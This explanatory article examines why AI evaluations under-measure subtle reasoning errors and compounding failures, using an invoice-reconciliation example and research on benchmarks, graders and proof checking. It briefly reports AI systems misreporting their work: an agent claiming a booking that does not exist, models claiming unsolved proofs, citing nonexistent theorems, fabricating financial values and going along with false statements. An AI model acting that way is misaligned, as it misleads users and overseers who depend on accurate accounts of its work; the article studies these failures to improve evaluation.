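# Why subtle reasoning errors and compounding failures in AI systems are under-evaluated

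## What makes a capability hard to measure?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do and how they fail. Most of it concerns language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators cannot observe a capability such as bookkeeping directly, so they infer it from how a system performs on particular tasks, much as a teacher infers a pupil's grasp of algebra from an exam. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from public institutes in nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "measurement construct" for whatever the evaluator is trying to infer.

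Inferring a capability from benchmark results is unreliable even for simple abilities. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports on a workshop where Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell, argued that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well but miss the underlying traits. Subtle errors and compounding failures make the inference even less reliable. A subtle error leaves the output looking correct to a quick reader or an automated check. A compounding failure occurs when a long task fails because later steps build on an early mistake, or because many small risks add up.

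### How a benchmark works

Evaluators compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Terms vary, but *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives typical definitions. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader scores some aspect of the attempt. It can be code, a human expert, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's work.

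*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which a language model has to build a tool that reviews supplier invoices and flags the ones a human should stop. The model isn't given the rule for what counts as a fault and has to get it from the client. The tool then reviews 60 invoices, and four graders score it. Code checks whether each decision to flag was right (30% of the score), what share of the faulty invoices the tool caught (30%), and whether it named the right type of fault (20%). An LLM judge rates the stated reasons (20%).

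A tool's score depends a good deal on the choice of graders. Suppose 12 of the 60 invoices are faulty and a tool flags none of them. It still makes the right decision on 48 invoices, or 80%, and only the grader that counts caught faults gives it zero.

### What changes with an agent

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or editing files, to complete a task. It needs a harness, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act repeatedly. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the graders. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific reproduction. One of the benchmark's graders had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

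An agent produces both a result and a trajectory, the full record of what it read, reasoned and did in one attempt. The two can differ, as when an agent finishes by reporting that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation.

### A month of invoices

Suppose a small American importer uses an AI agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices, 200 in all, with a total value of about $400,000. For each invoice, the agent identifies the supplier, finds the contract, converts foreign amounts into dollars, looks for the payment in the bank statement and posts an entry in the ledger.

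In one run, the agent converts a €10,000 invoice at last month's rate of $1.05 to the euro, when the correct rate is $1.08. It books $10,500 instead of $10,800. The error is subtle because the month's total is off by only $300, less than a tenth of one percent, and still looks plausible.

In another run, the agent misidentifies the sender of a bill at step 3. The bill is from Harlow Supply, but the agent picks Harlow Supplies, a different company in the firm's records. It then opens the wrong contract and notes a price difference that does not exist. It searches for a payment under the wrong name, finds none, lists the bill as unpaid and schedules a transfer to a company that sent no bill. This is a compounding failure, in which each later step would be competent if the identification were right.

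Both runs have counterparts in the literature. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which proposes teams of agents that check each other, lists payments split across periods and variations in supplier names among the things that make invoice matching hard. It adds that wrong amounts carry through to management reports and regulatory filings.

The closest measured case is *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from synthetic businesses. The models had to produce ledger entries, citing the supporting documents for each, and a final balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. In a closer study of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger citation instructions lowered that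 rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. This suggests that the errors came mainly from confusing similar documents rather than from following instructions carelessly.

The percentages from that test are a poor guide to current systems, because newer models have overtaken the ones tested and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. The kinds of error are more informative, and *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a similar one in later models. Reviewers found that otherwise valid financial results from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 occasionally contained fabricated values, which were hard to detect without detailed inspection.

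### Grading the result and grading the path

Outcome grading scores only the final answer or final state, while process grading scores the individual steps that led to it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares the two using LLM judges that audit a customer-support agent. One judge sees only the customer's goal and the agent's reply, and is instructed not to report a fault merely because it cannot see the steps. The other reads the whole trajectory, must name the first step that went wrong, and is instructed to treat a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure.

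Process grading needs a definition of a wrong step, and this is less simple than it sounds. In the supplier run, is step 4 wrong? The agent opened the contract that belongs to the company it had identified. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles the problem by labelling everything up to a given step, rather than the step alone. A step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Write y(t) = 1 if the first t steps contain an error and y(t) = 0 if they do not. Then

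y(t + 1) ≥ y(t),

because adding steps cannot remove an error from the record. In the supplier run y is 0 for steps 1 and 2 and stays at 1 from step 3 onward. The definition suits a mathematical argument. It suits an agent less well, since an agent that noticed the mix-up at step 30 and corrected the ledger would still carry a 1 to the end.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls outcome grading simple, objective and comparable across models, but also notes that a model can reach a correct answer through memorization or through errors that happen to cancel. Anthropic's guide leans towards outcome grading because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular steps penalizes them.

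Outcome grading can catch subtle errors, depending on what the grader compares. A grader with the correct figure for all 200 entries would catch the $300 error at once, but one that accepts any total within 1% would let through thirteen errors of that size in the same direction. A 1% tolerance is plausible. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes an earlier test on a real software company's books, in which the strongest models' balances after the first month were typically within 1% of those of human accountants. That is a respectable result, but a ledger with such balances could still contain many small mistakes. The grading criteria made a large difference in Tumpati and colleagues' closer study, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 57% on its entries when the grader ignored citations and 5% on a strict joint score that included them.

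Evaluators must also decide how to count repeated attempts, because the same agent can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a system has a 75% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. Pass@3 matters to a programmer who can test three drafts and keep the best, while pass^3 matters to the importer, who needs correct books every month.

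An average over many tasks hides this difference. One agent might succeed every time on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 75% chance on each task. Both average 75% on a single run, but the first agent's pass^3, averaged over the tasks, is 75% and the other's is 42%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by AI researchers to the American standards agency NIST, points out that a firm can work around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

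### The usual recipe

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes four properties that reasoning benchmarks have typically shared: the tasks are text-only, they are easy to grade, they take an expert no more than several hours, and human experts do better at them than AI systems. This design has lasted in part because such tests are cheap to run. The author now considers it obsolete because the best models have little room left to improve on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and proposes that designers give up at least one of the four properties. Each property also hides a class of failures.

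Text-only tasks don't reveal errors in visual perception. A clean transcript of an invoice, for example, has no smudged letterhead for an agent to misread. Tumpati and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, which replaces the messy layouts and missing pages of real accounts with clean text. In a visual test, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. Top models scored around 40%. The staff had no firm human baseline but estimated that a person could do the task in well under half an hour.

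Tests that are easy to grade can miss subtle errors, because a program can check a final answer against an answer key much more easily than it can judge the reasoning behind it. One alternative is to use an existing human grading process, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

Short tasks hide compounding failures. Suppose an agent misidentifies a supplier at step 3 and makes a false payment later as a result. If the test ended at step 3, the agent would lose only one mark and the payment would never be observed. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so even if errors are rare at each step, at least one is likely over a long enough task.

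Requiring that experts do better ensures that someone can recognize a wrong answer, but it has the less obvious drawback of excluding work in which no expert could readily spot the mistake. Designers can drop this requirement and still keep the grading easy, as Epoch AI does with a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify. Such a test extends the range of difficulty but does not expose errors that the program doesn't check for.

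### Three meanings of "long"

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, distinguishes three properties that discussions of long tasks often conflate. A task is long if it requires many decisions or actions in sequence. A model has a long context if it can read a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available in a later one.

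The importer's books show the difference between a long task, a long context and long-term memory. Reconciling 200 invoices at five or so actions each is a long task, even if the harness shows the model only one invoice at a time. Finding the largest invoice in a year of invoices pasted into a single prompt is a short task that requires a long context. An agent that recalls in April what it learned in March about the two Harlow companies has long-term memory, regardless of how long either job was.

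Early "long context" benchmarks filled a model's input with text, often synthetic, and tested whether the model could keep track of it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of these, where earlier scores had stayed below 40%. That is a large gain in reading, but weak evidence that the model could finish the importer's month without losing track of the work. Benchmarks also often don't record how long their tasks take. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found only one, GAIA, that gave clear human completion times for each level of difficulty.

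### The claim under test

"Under-evaluated" here means that evaluators measure subtle errors and compounding failures less than their importance warrants, not that nobody measures them. Britain's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses transcripts of its tests alongside the pass rates, and the International Network's guide also tells evaluators to read transcripts.

Some direct evidence supports the first half of the claim, that there is little measurement. The Princeton University comment says that current benchmark evaluations focus "almost exclusively" on accuracy, though its signatories are not neutral, since they are promoting their own framework for measuring reliability. The International Network's guide does not cover agents or long tasks and refers readers elsewhere. Of the 1,419 papers Chen and colleagues initially collected, only 10 were mainly about why long runs fail, how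 reliability scales or how to oversee long-running agents. That count is rough because one person classified the papers, largely by keyword rules, and gave each a single label.

It is harder to establish how much measurement these failures warrant, because that depends on how often they occur in real work and how much damage they do before someone notices. An Epoch AI writer, discussing trick questions that strong models still get wrong, suspects that such lapses matter little in practice because systems will catch their own mistakes during larger tasks. The supplier run matters little if agents usually do catch them, but if they usually don't, a high score on short tasks is much weaker evidence than it appears of how well an agent would handle a month of unattended bookkeeping.

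## Why do evaluators mostly test what is easy to grade?

An evaluator can test whether an agent can keep the importer's books by checking the finished ledger against an answer key or by paying an accountant to review it. Most benchmark designers choose the answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 81.3% used exact matching, which accepts only answers identical to the expected ones, for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings appeared in 13.0%, and only 1.8% relied on them alone. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

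The review relied a good deal on judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is too low to trust every percentage in the review, but it casts little doubt on a figure as high as 81%. The review also only covers papers up to 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on agents.

Designers also tend to reuse existing material, and 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle the awkward numbers that fill an importer's books.

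### The price of a grade

Once a test has an answer key, grading each additional system costs almost nothing and follows the same rules. Grading that requires judgement costs more, even when a language model does it. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and has 8,316 grading criteria. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of an LLM judge at $66 per paper for a small model and about $830 for a larger one. OpenAI also built a variant for groups that cannot afford the full test. It cuts grading to $10 per paper by not running the agent's code, so it doesn't check whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

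Ease of grading affects the choice of tasks even in tests made from real work. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, and human raters inspect the AI's output. But it includes only projects whose output a rater can judge by eye, and Epoch AI notes that this is why the collection leans towards multimedia work. Bookkeeping would fit badly because a ledger with the wrong exchange rate looks just like a correct one.

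### Paying experts

To test AI systems on long tasks, someone has to write each task, find out how long it takes a skilled person and grade the results. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can finish, paid people to do its tasks so that it could time them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher put the cost of those timings at over $150,000, or almost $900 for each of the suite's 170 tasks, excluding infrastructure and the bounty scheme. The researcher added that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

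RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, has a limit of eight hours per problem and draws on 71 attempts by human experts. In a later study, METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At that rate, 71 eight-hour attempts would cost about $85,000.

Costs like these help explain why GAIA is the only agent benchmark, among those Chen and colleagues checked, that gives clear human completion times. Three of the most widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench for software repair, WebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktop programs, give no human times in their papers. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, gives only "hours to days". Without human times, it is hard to tell how long a benchmark's tasks are or to compare them with tasks in other benchmarks.

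Running agents is expensive too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents under standard conditions, and its 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Hugging Face's article estimates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

Evaluators can reduce computation by testing on fewer items, but this works much better for simple questions than for agents. On question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut computation 100-fold to 200-fold and kept nearly the same ranking of models. The best comparable reduction for agents is between 2-fold and 3.5-fold.

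These savings also make rare failures harder to find. One method shrinks a test of 14,000 questions to 100, which is enough to estimate a model's score but far too few to reliably catch a mistake that occurs once in a thousand attempts. The method for agents keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. It therefore drops the tasks that agents almost always complete, where an occasional failure would be hardest for a user to anticipate.

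### Training on the same checks

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Each attempt needs a grade, and experts cannot grade millions of them, so developers have reason to choose tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how developers invest heavily in specialized training data, including practice environments for particular industries. A practice environment with an automatic grader is nearly a benchmark already, so work on one makes the other easier to build.

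This overlap could leave subtle errors uncorrected and undetected. Suppose a developer rewards a bookkeeping model whenever its monthly total is within 1% of the correct figure, and a benchmark applies the same tolerance. Training then doesn't discourage the $300 exchange-rate error, and the benchmark can't reveal it.

Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about grading intermediate steps, which is increasingly common in both training and testing. If developers and evaluators share a mistaken idea of what progress on a half-finished task looks like, the tests will tend to reward the same mistakes as the training. The survey offers this as a hypothesis and identifies no training method and benchmark shown to share such an error. Checking it would require step-by-step graders built on deliberately different assumptions, and they found no experiment of that kind.

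### One number for the launch table

Developers also benefit from scores that buyers and rivals can compare. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table showing the model's lead on nineteen benchmarks. An accountant's four-page critique of one ledger would not fit in such a table, and readers would have no earlier critiques of rival models to compare it with.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) grant that an average success rate gives developers a clean target, but object that it treats a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. Such scores can also seem more precise than they are. Only 16.0% of the papers in the Oxford-led review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a lead of one or two points is more than chance.

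### How many clean runs are enough?

Rare failures are costly to measure for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose an agent gets an invoice wrong with probability q, independently each time. The chance that it gets n invoices in a row right is (1 − q)^n. After n clean results, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The upper bound on q therefore solves

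(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

If the agent gets all 200 invoices right in a month, this rule shows only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%, or three wrong invoices a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, or one wrong invoice every five months, takes about 3,000 invoices with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

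If an expert needs 30 minutes to grade each result, grading 3,000 results takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that costs $225,000. Running the agent 3,000 times would cost about $5,500, roughly a fortieth as much, based on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of just under $2 per attempt. Longer tasks would narrow the gap because they cost more to run, but they would usually take longer to grade as well.

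The rule also assumes that the results are independent and that the test resembles the agent's real work. An agent that confuses Harlow Supply with Harlow Supplies may do so every time either company sends an invoice. Three thousand invoices from fifty suppliers therefore provide less information than three thousand independent ones would.

Some industries demand far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000, and the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone would take 300,000 failure-free trials to show the first and three billion failure-free hours to show the second. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore also model how a system can fail. Chen and colleagues found no general, tested theory of why long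 agent runs go wrong, so evaluators of agents have less to base such models on.

An automatic grader makes 3,000 runs practical, but it counts a run as clean whenever it cannot detect the error. The 3/n bound then covers only the kinds of failure that the grader can detect.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a grader that checks every entry against an answer key needs the key to be correct. Suppose the key for 3,000 invoices contains 30 mistakes. A perfect agent would appear to fail 30 times, and an agent that makes three real errors would appear to fail about 33 times. An evaluator who blames the key for these failures will usually be right, but will miss the agent's three real errors.

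Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found this happening in fifteen older benchmarks, covering areas including school mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Models' scores on tests like these had typically levelled off at around 90% to 95%. Researchers blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions and moved on to harder tests, so developers had little reason to eliminate the last few failures.

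The team gave questions from each benchmark to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One arithmetic problem, for example, began with the statement that you have 14 bags of cookies and ended with the question of how many bags you have, but the key listed the answer as 2. The researchers called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", meaning tests on which a reliable system should score 100%.

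Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen benchmarks where the team could make the comparison. The proportion varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 |

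Nearly all the failures on the pronoun test were real. Some failures also followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date. The search method has a more lasting weakness. It finds a faulty question only when at least one model's answer differs from the answer key, so if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the fault goes undetected and the models get full marks.

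Researchers have since found similar faults in coding benchmarks and in tests of agents. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. Researchers found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, and according to Hugging Face's article, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was higher than on the full set, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better, because a faulty answer key makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence. Consistency from run to run did not reliably improve, which suggests that faulty keys were not the main cause of the inconsistency.

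Errors in a benchmark can also make AI systems look less capable than they are. Chen and colleagues cite a re-examination of a phone-control benchmark on which the best agents had stalled at around 60%. Ambiguities and factual mistakes in the test were holding the scores down.

### Work on long tasks in 2026

Research on long tasks is growing quickly. Chen and colleagues' survey covers January 2024 to July 2026. In most of its six categories, between 58% and 77% of the papers date from 2026, although those seven months make up less than a quarter of the period. These percentages probably overstate the growth, because the first round of searches took at most 250 results per topic and the second favoured recent papers.

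The subject also looks less neglected after the second round. The first round put only 10 papers in the category for failures in long runs, but after 19 more targeted searches the category held 103. The original count therefore reflected the search terms as much as the field, though the category is still the smallest of the six. Benchmarks that test whether an agent improves from one task to the next are scarcer, with fewer than a dozen papers.

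The supply of long tests has not kept up with interest in them. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged test suite was nearly saturated and that it needed longer tasks. Epoch AI thinks the field has been slow to take on work that is hard to grade. It welcomes CRUX, a collaboration of researchers who test AI systems in real settings where no program can score the result.

### Do easy tests predict the rest?

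Some evidence suggests that scores on easy-to-grade tests are a good guide to how models would do on hard-to-grade ones, in which case the shortage of hard-to-grade tests would matter less. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's methods paragraph swaps those last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but the gap is small either way. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores accounts for about half of the variation in them.

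From these correlations, we can guess with fair confidence that a model far ahead of another on science questions will also be ahead on coding. They are less useful for choosing between current models. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this helps explain some of the high correlations, including on tests where current models differ.

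A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure how well any model performs. Suppose three models score 90%, 95% and 99% on short accounting questions and get 1%, 2% and 5% of monthly ledgers entirely right. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but none of the models is reliable enough to keep the importer's books.

Rabanser and colleagues tested more directly whether reliability improves with accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA. Their reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success. While accuracy rose, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

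That result comes partly from how the score is defined, because the researchers wanted it to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, and if it improves enough to succeed half the time, its score falls to 0. Reliability scores can therefore stay flat while agents fail less often overall. Vendrow and colleagues counted errors on easy questions and found that more capable models made fewer of them. A buyer can reasonably expect a stronger model to make fewer mistakes on average, but cannot infer from its accuracy that the remaining mistakes will be predictable.

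The correlations may also come partly from how the tests are graded. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests ranked the models about as similarly to knowledge tests as to other reasoning tests, which fits Epoch AI's findings. The researchers also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, meaning a model's readiness to decline harmful requests. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an LLM judge, predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by an LLM judge.

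If format matters that much, agreement among exact-match tests is weak evidence about work that needs an expert's judgement. To allow automatic scoring and save computation, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needs human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so we cannot tell from their study how weak the evidence is.

Epoch AI also considers two explanations for why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark data would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees a small hint of the second explanation in a weaker pattern, of only borderline significance, in which several Claude models do well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced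 mathematics.

If a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, progress on easy-to-grade tests should also reduce subtle errors, even if nobody measures them. But if developers are improving separate abilities one at a time, scores rise together only on the tasks they choose to work on. An error that neither the training reward nor the benchmark detects could then persist while every published score improves.

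## How are errors found inside reasoning that looks sound?

An answer key can't reveal faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199, can correctly answer 10,000 without a valid argument.

A model might make two errors that cancel. For example, when adding the first hundred odd numbers, it might take the hundredth to be 200 instead of 199, and then take the average to be half of the largest number instead of half the sum of the smallest and the largest. It would still get the correct average, 100, and multiplying by 100 would give the correct sum, 10,000.

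Or it might skip a proof. The model notices that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², assumes that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and answers 100². The assumption is true, but three cases don't prove it. The proof needs one more line. The odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, and

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²,

so whenever the pattern holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. A model could even guess the answer, since 10,000 is a likely-looking round number.

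A claim generalized from a few cases can fail in others. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In a long proof, such a false claim is hard to spot because every step after it may be valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how one wrong assertion can leave the rest of an argument "locally valid but globally unsound".

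### Experts read the proofs

In early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests that ask only for a number. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade full proofs instead. Eleven models each tried the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points.

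Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 stated that it could not give a rigorous proof.

The judges also recorded the first error in each solution. Faulty logic was the most common kind. For example, Claude 3.7 showed that a claim held for one index, then generalized it to all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps as "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. Calculations were mostly correct. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

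These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform that continually tests models on mathematics, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 Olympiad. A panel of LLM judges graded the solutions, and people then reviewed every one. The two works disagree about the starting point. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score by a model released before the 2025 contest at just under 5%, while Petrov and colleagues report about 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement is very large by either account, though the contest's six problems are too few to rank the leading models against each other.

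Models do worse on advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 245 proof problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones.

Those two figures come from an automatic grader, which makes mistakes of its own. In a check on 94 proofs that the researchers had kept out of its training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones. If the same rates applied to the main test, a model that wrote valid proofs a fraction t of the time would score

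0.794t + 0.15(1 − t),

and a score of 64.5% would mean that about 77% of its proofs were valid. The true correction is probably smaller, because the researchers had deliberately chosen proofs that were hard to judge for the check.

There is less evidence from research mathematics. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians posed research questions and AI systems tried to answer them with full proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) draws on expert reports for 16 of these proofs, which identified 24 errors across 13 of them. The sample is small and excludes one of the four systems because its proofs each contained a large number of errors.

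MathArena also has an easier way to expose bad proofs: it asks models to prove false statements. Its designers took 87 results from the abstracts of recent papers and altered each one to make it false, for example by reversing an implication. Any "proof" of such a statement must contain an error, so an LLM judge only has to check whether the model claimed to have a proof, without finding the error. GPT-5.5 made no such claim 72% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Asking for a proof implies that the statement is true, so these figures partly measure how readily a model goes along with its user. Going along with a false statement is still a serious weakness in a research assistant, since researchers often don't know whether what they want to prove is true.

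### Labelling the steps

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. They usually split a solution into numbered steps, have experts label each step as right or wrong, and then test whether an automated grader can find the errors without seeing the labels. The grader may be a model trained for the purpose or a general language model given suitable instructions.

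In the most common version of the task, the grader must either mark the whole proof correct or give the number of the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first wrong step as the earliest one that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, and reports separate scores for recognizing a bad proof and for finding the error. A grader that names step 7 when the first error is in step 4 gets credit only for recognizing that the proof is bad.

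Kong and colleagues object that the first error in a proof is often not the one that matters. If a proof has a slip of notation in step 2 and a fatal gap in step 9, a grader that stops at step 2 misses the reason the proof fails. Their experts therefore read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix.

Two datasets established the method. PRM800K labels about 800,000 steps in 75,000 mathematical solutions, and researchers use it to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. ProcessBench has about 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. Its problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions, but only about a tenth lack a short final answer that a grader could check instead of the reasoning.

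*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked 42% of the steps wrong because they were false, poorly justified or based on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

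The researchers scored graders with a measure that penalizes both leniency and excessive strictness. If a grader accepts a share a of the sound items and catches a share c of the faulty ones, its score is

2ac / (a + c).

A grader that accepts everything catches no errors and scores 0, while one that flips a coin scores 50%. When the task was to find the first error, a leading process reward model scored 78% on ProcessBench but only 37% on the new test, and Meta's Llama 3.3 dropped from 58% to 2.5%. The weaker graders failed because they marked nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for all inputs after showing it for only one, and a fairly strong grader accepted the step.

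GPT-5 did much better, scoring 86% at labelling individual steps and 70% at naming the first error. Its score for naming the first error rose to 76% when it had to label every step and the researchers took the first error from its labels. Longer reasoning also helped the graders tested, but taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by a smaller model did not.

Pandit and colleagues also criticize process reward models in general. In their view, these models estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is valid. The unproved claim about odd numbers leads to the right answer, so such a model might rate it highly.

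### Newer judges, harder proofs

Kong and colleagues tested newer LLM judges on 888 proofs that experts had labelled. The main weakness was again leniency. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught 73% of the invalid proofs but also rejected 21% of the valid ones. The researchers attributed nearly all of these wrongful rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

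The judges also reached the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues required a judge's explanation to match the experts' analysis as well, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 correctly rejected fell from 73% to 55%. The average drop across all the judges was 12 percentage points. Checking only an LLM judge's verdicts therefore misses faulty reasoning, just as checking only a model's final answers does.

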